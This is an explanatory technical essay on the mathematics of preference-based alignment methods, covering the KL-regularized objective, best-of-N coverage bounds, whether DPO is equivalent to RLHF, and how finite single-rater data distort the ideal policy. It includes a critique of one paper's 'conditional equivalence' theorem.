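# The gap between formal guarantees and implemented procedures in alignment method papers

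## What does a theorem in an alignment paper promise?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their developers and users intend. Many of the standard methods for language models, the systems behind chatbots, start from judgments about which of two answers is better, then adjust the model or its output to make the better kind of answer more common. Papers that introduce such methods often contain a theorem, usually about an idealized procedure with exact sampling, a perfect measure of quality and unlimited data. The experiments in the same paper use a less demanding procedure. Judging how far the theorem applies to that procedure requires some vocabulary and one piece of mathematics that appears in nearly every paper of this kind.

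### Policies, preferences and scorers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a given prompt, it assigns a probability π(y) to every possible response y. Researchers who view the model this way call it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a decision rule. Alignment methods start with a model that can already follow instructions, the reference policy π_ref, and are designed to improve it without changing it too much, since it already has most of what makes the model useful.

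The data are pairwise preferences, in which a person or another model sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, represents these choices numerically. It assumes that each response has a reward r and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A response has a 73% chance of being preferred if its reward is one point higher than the other's, and an 88% chance if it is two points higher. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every reward changes none of the predicted choices.

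Nobody observes r directly, so developers fit a reward model to the recorded choices and use its output in place of the true reward. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number. A scorer is any function that rates outputs in place of the true goal, such as a reward model, classifier, cost model or AI judge. Lambert describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

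Two families of methods use these ingredients. Preference optimization changes the model's weights. Its classical form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model and then trains the policy to score well on it; direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Guidance steers the model while it generates, without changing its weights, for instance by raising the probability of tokens that a scorer favors. Best-of-N sampling, a simple relative of guidance, draws N responses and returns the one with the highest score. Developers usually apply more than one such method to a real model. The 2026 training recipes that Lambert describes have several stages, and in some of them developers train about ten specialist models and merge their skills into one.

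### The objective and its solution

Most of the theory in both families goes back to one objective:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π gives more probability to responses that π_ref rarely produces. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, so a large β keeps the policy close to π_ref and a small β allows it to move further away for higher reward.

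This problem has an exact solution, and the proof is short. Define a candidate policy by

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where the sum runs over all responses and Z is simply the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take logarithms and rearrange, and the reward becomes r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. Substitute that for r in the objective. The π_ref terms cancel and what remains is

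J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal (Gibbs' inequality), so π* is the unique maximizer. Lambert goes through the same argument line by line in *Lecture 6* of his course.

The solution, called the tilted distribution, is the reference distribution with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by β. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as an application of Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, the weight becomes a power of that probability, the form guidance papers tend to use.

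To see what tilting does, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1. The weights are 0.6, 0.3·e ≈ 0.82 and 0.1·e² ≈ 0.74, which sum to Z ≈ 2.15. Dividing by Z gives π* ≈ (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). Average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.06 and the KL penalty is 0.30, so J is about 0.77. A policy that always gave the best response would get a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30, so its J would be −0.30, lower than the reference policy's 0.5.

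The ideal policy in this example still produces the second-best response more often than the best one, even though it is the optimum of the stated objective. The reference policy favored the second-best response by three to one, and a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds by only e ≈ 2.72. Halving β makes the best response the most likely, with probability 0.66.

The proof nowhere uses the fact that the outputs are text. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives it for any reference distribution, provided that Z is finite, and applies it both to a generator's outputs and to the random noise from which the generator starts. On the guidance side, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) aims at the same tilted distributions while the model generates, because they give the best possible trade between reward and KL divergence. (Its β is the inverse of the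 one used here, so a large value there means more pursuit of reward. Conventions differ between papers, and it pays to check.)

The target is therefore known exactly, but it is hard to reach, first because Z is hard to compute. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) represents a response as a sequence of H tokens from a vocabulary V, which gives |V|^H possible responses. For a vocabulary of 100,000 and responses of 200 tokens, the sum that defines Z has 10^1000 terms. Z can be estimated by averaging exp(r/β) over draws from the reference policy, but rare draws with high rewards dominate the average. In the three-response example with β = 0.1, the third response supplies more than 99.9% of Z, although it turns up in only one draw out of ten. A correct proof of a hard theorem might turn up in one draw out of a million.

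Many methods avoid computing Z. It is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels from any formula that uses only differences in reward between those responses, such as the Bradley–Terry model. DPO relies on this cancellation.

How rare the good responses are deserves its own measure, which the literature calls coverage. Huang and colleagues define it as

C = E_π*[π*(y)/π_ref(y)],

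the average under the good policy of how much more often it gives a response than the reference policy does. Their π* can be any policy with high reward that one cares to compare against, the tilted distribution included. The smallest possible value is 1, when the two policies agree. In the example C is about 1.78, of which the third response alone contributes 1.18, and for a policy that always gave the third response it would be 10. A large C is bad news for any method that learns or selects from the reference policy's own samples. Huang and colleagues prove a floor, for values of C from 16 upward: whatever algorithm one picks, there is some true reward, and some scorer with mean squared error ε², for which the algorithm falls short of the good policy by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). More computation cannot get below it.

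### Taking a guarantee apart

For any guarantee, it helps to ask what object it concerns, what it assumes, what quantity it bounds, and whether the experiments measure that quantity.

The main guarantee for best-of-N sampling in Huang and colleagues concerns the response that best-of-N returns, and anyone can run that procedure exactly as written. The guarantee assumes independent draws from the reference policy, a bounded true reward, and a scorer whose average squared error on those draws is ε². It bounds regret, the gap in true reward between a good policy and the procedure, and the bound depends on N, the coverage and ε². One of their experiments uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and records whether the final answer is correct, which is about as close to a true reward as an experiment can get.

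*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes constrained preference optimization (CPO), a variant of DPO that subtracts a margin, scaled by a parameter γ, from each comparison during training. The theorem is that if γ is at least some threshold γ*, CPO's optimal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one for every pair in the dataset. The tilted distribution in the three-response example does not have this property.

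The theorem applies to the population optimum, the policy that minimizes the loss with unlimited data and perfect optimization, not to the network that a training run produces. It bounds the sign of a log-ratio on the training pairs, so it doesn't establish how the policy behaves on new prompts or with responses outside the dataset. It also doesn't predict the win rate measured in the experiments, which is the share of comparisons in which an AI judge prefers the model's response to another model's. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, CPO reaches 25.15% against 24.60% for DPO, and on Arena-Hard, 32.6% against 28.9%.

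The formula for the threshold γ* contains differences in true reward, which nobody knows, but γ* still has a computable upper bound. The preferred response has the higher true reward under the Bradley–Terry model, so setting the difference to zero can only raise the threshold, and algebra then shows that γ* is below β/e. This bound is 0.037 at β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues use when measuring how often the reference policy causes trouble. Their main experiments use γ = 0.25, well above the bound.

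But in their test of different settings, 0.10 and 0.15 are also above the theorem's threshold, and the win rate there is only 20 to 21%, compared with 26 to 28% from 0.20 upward. They attribute the drop to a margin that is too small to be effective. If the runs used the same β, the theorem as printed doesn't support that explanation, because it gives the same guarantee at all of these settings, so something outside the theorem accounts for the difference.

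### Where a paper can depart from its theorem

The gap is most obvious in the data. Theorems about the population optimum assume unlimited comparisons from a fixed, known source, but developers have a finite dataset. The open Tülu 3 recipe that Lambert describes uses about a million preference pairs, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Some proofs also require on-policy data, meaning samples from the policy being updated, while the dataset may contain responses from an earlier version or a different model.

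The model class is the set of policies that the network can represent. Many proofs assume realizability, meaning that this class contains the ideal solution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* notes that the tilted distribution is defined by a formula, with no guarantee that any architecture can express it. In general, one can ask only for the closest policy that the network can express. Yang and colleagues allow for the resulting error in their equivalence theorem and expect it to be small for large networks.

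The scorer replaces the true reward, and an optimizer or sampler then searches for responses with high scores, including those the scorer rates too high. A scorer with a small average error on the reference policy's responses can still make large errors on rare ones.

The sampler matters most for guidance. If the reward has a known maximum r_max, we can sample exactly from the tilted distribution without computing Z by drawing from π_ref and keeping each draw with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). This keeps 29% of the draws in the three-response example. For long text with a small β it could keep almost none, so practical methods choose each token using an estimate of how good the completion will be.

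Yang and colleagues state a theorem that CPO does not converge to a certain set of bad policies. In the proof, they use the loss's convexity in the log-probabilities to conclude that gradient descent finds the global optimum. But gradient descent on a neural network updates the weights, and a loss that is convex in the log-probabilities need not be convex in the weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they claim only convergence to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, which is a much weaker guarantee.

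Finally, the code may differ from the printed algorithm. CPO's margin contains the term 1/π_ref(y), the reciprocal of the probability of a whole response. For a 200-token response with an average token probability of one half, this term is about 10^60, and even multiplied by 0.25 it would be far larger than everything else in the loss. The working code presumably rescales it somehow, but the printed algorithm includes no such step.

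### False theorems, false assumptions and procedures nobody ran

A guarantee can also fail because the theorem is wrong. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used a checker built on the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, 54% of them mathematical. It found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of papers from the ICLR conference, 30.8% from the NeurIPS conference and 36.0% from the journal TMLR. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 flagged mistakes they examined. These figures don't measure how often theorems are false, because "substantive" mistakes include misdescribed datasets as well as invalid proofs. They may also undercount mistakes, since the checker caught only 60% of the errors that the researchers planted to test it.

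Formal checking, in which a computer verifies each step of a proof, has found similar problems in neighboring fields. *KAPPA* (2026) describes how AI agents and the proof language Lean were used to check three statistics papers. The check found nine problems that published corrections had not covered. Most were missing conditions for edge cases of a definition, but two were theorems that are false as stated. *ProofLoom* (2026) covers 33 pieces of theory in stochastic optimization, the mathematics behind neural-network training, and lists 28 discrepancies affecting 22 of them. Some are mismatches between the algorithm and its analysis, and the paper notes that the final convergence theorems are not all false.

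Many such slips are harmless. The CPO guarantee has one that can be fixed by changing one symbol. The theorem allows γ to equal γ*, but the lemma behind it requires γ to be strictly larger. In the three-response example, γ* is about 0.0074 for the top two responses. At exactly that value, the optimal policy gives them equal probability, although the theorem guarantees that the better one is more probable.

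Machine checking should make false theorems rarer, but it doesn't ensure that a theorem is the right one to prove. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) explains that in pure mathematics, a successful check establishes the proposition as someone encoded it, relative to its definitions, imported results and axioms. Similarly, a valid proof that assumes a perfect scorer will pass even if the real scorer makes errors.

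A theorem can also be true when its assumptions do not hold in the experiments, and CPO is again an example. Yang and colleagues derive their loss by approximating a modified RLHF objective, and they bound the approximation error when γ ≤ β·p_min·e^(−2R/β)/(2e), where p_min is a lower limit on the probability that the reference policy gives to any response in the dataset and R is the largest magnitude of the reward. They call this condition mild. Since p_min is at most 1, the right-hand side is at most β/(2e), or about 0.018 at β = 0.1, and it is practically zero for responses of realistic length. The experiments use γ = 0.25, so at β = 0.1 the bound does not cover the trained models, even if it is correct. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that their guarantee about preferred responses holds without the bound, but their claim that the loss stays close to the RLHF objective depends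 on it.

The remaining case is a theorem about a procedure that the paper does not test. The same paper introduces a second variant, E-CPOC, and its theorem on equivalence with a constrained form of RLHF is about that variant. "Equivalence" here means that E-CPOC's optimal policy prefers the chosen response at least as strongly, which is an inequality in one direction. The paper leaves experiments with E-CPOC to future work. Its benchmark results are all for CPO, so the theorem does not apply to the algorithm that produced the win rates.

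## Is direct preference optimization equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) under ideal conditions. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, showed that its single supervised loss has the same solution as the two training stages of RLHF. Their argument requires enough data, spread widely enough over the possible responses. It also requires a network that can express the ideal policy and people whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and more data cannot guarantee either of these. Yang and colleagues argue that the equivalence requires one further condition, but it does not.

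### From the RLHF solution to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the formula for the tilted distribution π*, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z.

Substitute this for both rewards in the Bradley–Terry model, and the Z terms cancel:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β·log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β·log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))).

The formula for the probability that a person picks y₁ now contains two policies and no reward. This step assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If people choose in some other way, the formula does not give the actual probability.

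Next, DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ, with weights θ, in the place of π*, and looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most likely. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

L(θ) = −E[log σ(β·log(π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β·log(π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)))].

Researchers call β·log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) the implicit reward. DPO is ordinary reward-model fitting in which the policy also serves as the reward model. Replacing π* with π_θ assumes realizability, which means that some setting of the weights reproduces π*.

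It remains to check that the minimum is where it should be. Write δ for a policy's log-ratio between two responses, log π(y₁) − log π(y₂), and let p be the true share of people who prefer y₁. The pair contributes −p·log σ(z) − (1 − p)·log σ(−z) to the loss, where z = β(δ_θ − δ_ref). The derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = p. Under Bradley–Terry, p = σ(Δr), where Δr is the reward difference, and therefore

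δ_θ = δ_ref + Δr/β.

That is exactly the log-ratio of π*. The argument assumes the population optimum, which requires p to be the true share. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, so the observed p is 0 or 1 and the optimum diverges.

The equation also constrains only the pairs of responses compared in the data. Take the earlier example, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1. If the data compare only the first two responses, DPO fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not the probability of the third. The ideal policy (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) then has the same loss as (0.004, 0.006, 0.99). The comparisons determine the whole policy only if they link all the responses, directly or through intermediate ones. Yang and colleagues require this condition, a "connected comparison graph," when they extend a result about pairs to whole policies.

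### When a network cannot express the ideal

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization, but networks that are limited in what they can represent. It judges each final policy by J with the true reward. The outcome depends on what each network can represent.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy express π*? | Which method wins |
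|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither: both reach π* |
| Yes | No | RLHF is never worse and sometimes strictly better |
| No | Yes | DPO is never worse and sometimes strictly better |
| No | No | No general winner |

When the policy class is too limited but the reward model is not, RLHF learns the reward exactly and then finds the highest J that the policy class allows. DPO selects the policy whose implicit rewards best predict the comparisons, without evaluating J, so another policy in the class may have a higher J. Online DPO, which draws new pairs from the current policy during training, does not always close this gap. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which the gap remains even with a sampler designed to close it.

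When only the reward model is too limited, RLHF loses information before policy training begins. In the extreme case, the reward model can only give every response the same score, and RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO avoids this loss because it trains the policy directly on the preference data, without a separate reward model.

If neither the reward model nor the policy network can represent its target exactly, the result depends on how the reward functions that the reward model can express relate to the implicit rewards that the policy can express. If the two sets are the same, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both. If one set contains the other, Shi and colleagues find that RLHF wins in some environments and DPO in others, so a more expressive reward model doesn't guarantee that RLHF wins.

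Which row describes a real language model? Shi and colleagues argue that, at equal size, the policy is the more likely of the two to fall short. A reward model reads a finished response and scores it. A policy has to choose each token in the right proportion, and for π* that proportion depends on

β·log E[exp(r/β)],

where the average runs over all the ways the reference policy might finish the response. This is a value function, and it mixes the reward with the habits of the reference policy. A simple reward can have a complicated value function. The argument is plausible, but it compares networks of equal size, and developers have often used reward models much smaller than their policies. Shi and colleagues themselves cite a reward model of 6 billion weights paired with a policy of 175 billion.

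Their experiments follow the table. They used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million weights, on a dataset of safety-related prompts, with an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak and lost when the reward model was weak, whether or not the policy was weak too. These results support the theory a little less than they appear to. "Strong" and "weak" only approximate the theorems' yes-or-no conditions, and nobody can confirm that a fully trained GPT-2 contains π*. In the runs with a strong reward model, RLHF received the harmlessness scorer itself, so it did not have to learn a reward model.

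### DPO as a reward estimator

DPO always succeeds in a trivial sense, because every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Replacing r in J with the implicit reward of π_θ gives −β·KL(π‖π_θ), which is highest at π = π_θ. A more useful measure of DPO's success is how close that implicit reward comes to the true one.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO's population optimum is the implicit reward that minimizes a weighted sum of KL divergences between the true choice probabilities and the predicted ones. The sum runs over all pairs, and each pair's weight is the number of times the dataset compares it. This minimization projects the true reward onto the set of implicit rewards that the network can express. If the true reward is in that set, the sum can reach zero, every pair's predicted probabilities match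 the true ones, and the weights make no difference. Otherwise DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and errors on pairs that are compared more often count for more.

The original derivation avoids this by assuming a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response to every possible prompt. In the conference talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan describes it as a model where you can "wiggle each output probability independently". A real network has billions of weights, but there are vastly more possible texts, so changing one probability changes others.

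Gopalan and colleagues show what can go wrong when a policy has a single weight, θ. Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, and the reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. Raising θ favors the first response at the expense of the second, which has the highest reward. The implicit rewards are (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to an irrelevant additive constant, so no θ can reproduce the true rewards.

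Now suppose that nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses. People prefer the first, with a reward difference of 1, and DPO matches this by setting βθ close to 1. This fits the pair in the data but gets the pair that matters most wrong. At β = 1, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 9%, and average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the same weight to about −1 and reach an average reward of 2.42.

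Scarce data and poor optimization do not explain the result, because the example has unlimited comparisons and the loss is minimized exactly. Poor coverage does not explain it either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference policy does.

DPO moves in the wrong direction in this example only if the data are lopsided. When the other two pairs are equally frequent, the comparison of the first and third responses must be more than about 3.65 times as common as each of them. With equal counts for all three pairs, DPO moves in the right direction and reaches a reward of 2.17 at β = 1, which is better than the reference policy but worse than RLHF. Gopalan and colleagues describe the pairs as draws from the reference policy, then treat the counts as fixed in advance. Draws from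 this uniform reference policy would give equal counts, so the failure requires pairs from another source, as when developers reuse comparisons between other models' responses.

It is hard to say how much of this carries over to large models. The projection result and the reversal in the one-weight example hold for any β. The rest of the analysis replaces the curved set of implicit rewards with a flat approximation, which is accurate when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference, but typical training uses a small β, such as 0.1. Comparing the number of weights with the number of texts shows that the true reward probably lies outside the set, but does not show how far outside.

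The paper's remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free offset to each response's reward to absorb the reward differences that the policy cannot express. AuxDPO allows only offsets that, to a first approximation, have no effect on the best θ. In the example, subtracting 1 from every reward gives (1, 2, 0), which equals (−½, ½, 0) plus (1½, 1½, 0). The second part is an allowed offset because the single weight cannot raise the first two responses together. The policy then only has to match (−½, ½, 0), whatever the counts. At β = 1 this gives θ = −0.5, which is in the right direction but only half as far as the exact optimum, because the guarantee is for large β.

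When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the general preference dataset UltraFeedback, AuxDPO reached 39.3% on the MMLU-Pro exam questions, against 27.1% for DPO and 25.4% for the model before this training. Misspecification may not fully explain this large gain. The implementation gives each response in the dataset its own offset and replaces the strict restriction on the offsets with a penalty. In the theory, there are far more possible responses than weights, which leaves many harmless directions for the offsets. But a training run has far more weights than responses, so strictly enforcing the restriction on the sample would generally force every offset to zero. The offsets have an effect only because the penalty is soft, so they may be acting as some other kind of regularizer.

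### Preferences that no score can represent

So far a true reward has existed, and the networks failed to express it. People's preferences may not come from a reward at all. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test for this. Let f(a, b) be the log-odds that people prefer response a to response b, so that f = 0 means an even split and f = 1 means 73%. The Bradley–Terry model holds if and only if, for every three responses,

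f(a, b) + f(b, c) + f(c, a) = 0.

If f(a, b) = s(a) − s(b) for some score s, the scores cancel around the triangle, so the condition holds. Conversely, suppose the condition holds, and define s(a) = f(a, o) for any fixed response o. The condition on the triangle a, b, o, together with f(b, a) = −f(a, b), gives f(a, b) = s(a) − s(b).

Cyclic preferences, in which people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, fail the test, but preferences with a clear order can fail it too. Suppose 73% prefer a to b, 73% prefer b to c, and 73% prefer a to c. The sum is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A score that fits the first two figures would have to predict 88% for the third. With equally frequent comparisons, the best compromise predicts about 66% for the two neighboring pairs and 80% for a against c, so it is wrong on all three.

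Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average of the squared triangle sum over random triples. Their upper bound on the excess loss of the best score has two parts, one for the limits of the network and one for the triangle-curl. A bigger network can make the first part arbitrarily small but doesn't reduce the second. Under extra boundedness assumptions, they also prove a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl, so some excess loss is unavoidable whenever the triangle-curl is nonzero, however large the network.

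This is a problem for the claim that DPO recovers what people want, but it applies equally to RLHF, whose usual reward model has the same logistic loss and the same restriction to score differences. Given the same comparisons and networks that can represent any function, both methods reach the same compromise score and the same tilted distribution. Neither has a "true reward" to define the right answer, and the compromise again depends on how often the dataset compares each pair.

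Wills and colleagues also explain what a low DPO loss guarantees about how often training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, compared with the reference policy. This rate falls short of the best achievable rate by at most √2 times the square root of the excess loss. A policy can achieve a perfect rate and still give the rejected response the higher probability if the reference policy favored it strongly enough. Both responses can also become less likely than they were under the reference policy.

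### The "conditional equivalence" theorem

Policies that lower the DPO loss while still preferring the rejected response are the main worry of Yang and colleagues, who argue that the equivalence is "conditional rather than universal". Their theorem, in a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, is that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if

δ_ref > −Δr/β

for every pair in the dataset, with δ and Δr now taken as preferred minus rejected. Since π* has log-ratio δ_ref + Δr/β, the condition amounts to saying that π* gives the preferred response the higher probability. They report that it fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. If they are right, DPO's link to RLHF is broken for almost half of an ordinary dataset.

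A small example tests the claim. Take the second and third responses from the earlier prompt, with reference probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, rewards 1 and 2, and β = 1. The third response is better, but its reference log-ratio against the second is log(0.1/0.3) ≈ −1.10. This is below the threshold of −1, so the condition fails, and π* gives the worse response the higher probability (0.38 against 0.34). Under DPO, people prefer the third response 73% of the time, so the loss is lowest where σ(z) = 0.73, and the log-ratio ends at −1.10 + 1 = −0.10. This is the same log-ratio as under π*, so the two methods agree exactly, even though the policy they agree on favors the worse response.

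This calculation is valid whatever the sign of the result. With Bradley–Terry labels and an unrestricted policy, π* minimizes the population DPO loss whether or not the condition holds, so the "only if" half of the theorem is false in that setting.

The error in Yang and colleagues' proof is that it counts only the comparisons that the preferred response wins. They start at π*, shift a little probability from the rejected response to the preferred one, and conclude that the DPO loss decreases. But in the example the preferred response loses 27% of the comparisons, and the DPO loss on those comparisons increases. At π* the two effects cancel to first order, as they must at a minimum. The proof also never uses the assumption that the condition fails. If it were sound, it would also apply where the condition holds, contradicting the "if" half of the same theorem, whose proof does use Bradley–Terry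 probabilities.

Other parts of the paper agree with the calculation. According to an appendix, the substitution behind DPO is valid whatever the sign of π*'s log-ratio, although the main text calls the condition essential to the derivation. The proof of the guarantee for CPO, the paper's own method, puts DPO's optimum at δ_ref + Δr/β, which is π*. The equivalence proof for E-CPOC, the variant the paper does not test, uses the claim that the loss is lowest when predicted and true choice probabilities match. With the extra margin set to zero, the same argument proves that DPO finds π* with no condition on the reference policy.

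One way to partly defend the "only if" is to assume that each pair has a single fixed label. The loss then keeps falling as the log-ratio grows, so DPO's optimum lies at infinity while RLHF's stays finite. Yang and colleagues appeal to this when they clarify the assumption. But in that case the methods differ for every pair, including those that satisfy the condition. A policy with an infinite log-ratio also gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, so the failure they warn about would not occur at the optimum.

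The other is to require more than equivalence, and count a method as aligned only when its optimum gives every preferred response the higher probability. The condition is then exactly right for π*, and so for both RLHF and DPO.

Yang and colleagues know that RLHF leads to the same outcome. They argue that RLHF reaches it explicitly, as the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and that a developer who dislikes it can lower β or improve the reward model. With DPO, they argue, the loss falls, but nothing in the training curve shows that the policy still prefers rejected responses. This is a fair practical warning, although developers can lower β in DPO too.

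Their objection about training dynamics also has some merit. The weight on a pair's gradient is σ(−β(δ_θ − δ_ref)), which starts at one half and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. The reference log-ratios in their data have a standard deviation of about 47. For a pair that starts at −47, with β = 0.1, the weight is below 1% by the time the policy rates the two responses equally, so the pair then contributes little to the gradient. This is a problem for a developer who wants the order to flip, but not for one who wants π*, which is close to the reference on such a pair unless the reward difference is large.

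The 45.5% violation rate also depends on the scale of the reward scores. The measured average of Δr/β is 0.20, which at β = 0.1 means an average reward difference of 0.02. On the Bradley–Terry scale, people would then prefer the "preferred" response only 50.5% of the time, so the scores are probably on some other scale. The violation rate would probably remain high after correcting for this. If the log-ratios are roughly normally distributed, even a reward difference of 1 would leave more than a third of the pairs in violation. Such a wide spread in the log-ratios suggests that the condition partly measures length, since each extra token lowers the probability of a whole response. A correct answer can therefore fail the condition because it is longer, which makes ranking responses by raw probability a strange standard for a good policy.

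Their experiments support the narrower claim that DPO does badly with a bad reference policy. To make the reference worse, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the remainder. CPO beat DPO by 8 to 12 points in length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's bias toward long answers. They did not train an RLHF policy from the same references, so the results cannot show that DPO differs from RLHF. A policy that optimized the RLHF objective would also have stayed near the bad reference. In another test, they ran DPO with negative reference log-ratios raised to zero, which directly removes the supposed cause of the problem. The win rate was 17.9%, against 28.4% for CPO, so correcting those pairs does not fully explain CPO's advantage.

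## What changes when the preference data are finite?

The ideal policy depends on the share of people who prefer one response to another, and a dataset contains only an estimate of that share, often from one person. Write α for the share of raters who prefer y₁ to y₂. Under the Bradley–Terry model, α/(1 − α) is the exponential of the reward difference, so the earlier formula for the ideal policy's log-ratio becomes

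π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, derive this formula for a policy that perfectly optimizes either the DPO or the RLHF objective. The exponent 1/β makes the target very sensitive to α. Suppose that the reference policy is a hundred times less likely to produce y₁ than y₂, and that β = 0.1. If 60% of raters prefer y₁, the odds are 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58. The probability ratio of y₁ to y₂ rises from 0.01 to 0.58, so the ideal policy still favors y₂, the response that most raters rejected. It starts to favor y₁ when about 61% of raters prefer it, and at 70% it is about 48 times as likely to produce y₁ as y₂.

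The exponent also amplifies sampling error. With 100 raters for this pair, the standard error of the estimated share is about 5 percentage points. The target ratio is 0.07 if the estimate is 55% and 4.9 if it is 65%.

### One rater per comparison

Hardly any dataset has a hundred raters per pair. Chen and colleagues note that the vast majority either use a single rater or release only the majority's choice. A single vote for y₁ makes the estimate of α equal to 1, and the formula then gives an infinite ratio for every value of β. If the true share is 60%, four votes in ten lead to an infinite ratio in the wrong direction. (When every possible rater would agree, an infinite ratio is the correct optimum. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing that case with a single recorded vote.)

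Normally β determines which policy minimizes the loss. With one label per pair, the loss has no finite minimizer, so the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy.

The problem is less severe in a real network because it can't fit every pair separately, so votes on similar pairs partly average out. RLHF also has a separately learned reward function, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes as an important source of regularization. DPO lacks one and may converge to a policy that always gives the same response. Developers who use DPO therefore have to stop training early, so the strength of regularization depends partly on the number of training steps and not only on β.

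### Rankings that training leaves wrong

To see how close trained models come to the formula, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response the higher probability. They tested four older open models with about 7 billion weights each: Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They compared the results with an idealized ranking accuracy, the accuracy a model would have if it matched the formula exactly.

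On the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with rated responses, the models reached 40 to 42% accuracy. The idealized accuracy depends on β, and its median over a range of β values was 93 to 99%. When Chen and colleagues adjusted the probabilities for response length, the models reached 53 to 54%, against idealized medians of 73 to 98%. The gap between actual and median idealized accuracy was smallest for Gemma with the length adjustment (19 points) and largest for Llama 2 without it (59 points).

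An accuracy of 40% is worse than guessing, probably in part because preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. The idealized accuracy is too high if agreement among a few raters overstates the true share. Where the estimated share was 100%, Chen and colleagues had to substitute a slightly lower number to keep the formula finite. At β = 0.1, a share of 99% multiplies the ratio by almost 10²⁰, enough to correct nearly any ranking.

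They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In the Pythia run they show in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially wrong rankings by the time validation loss was lowest.

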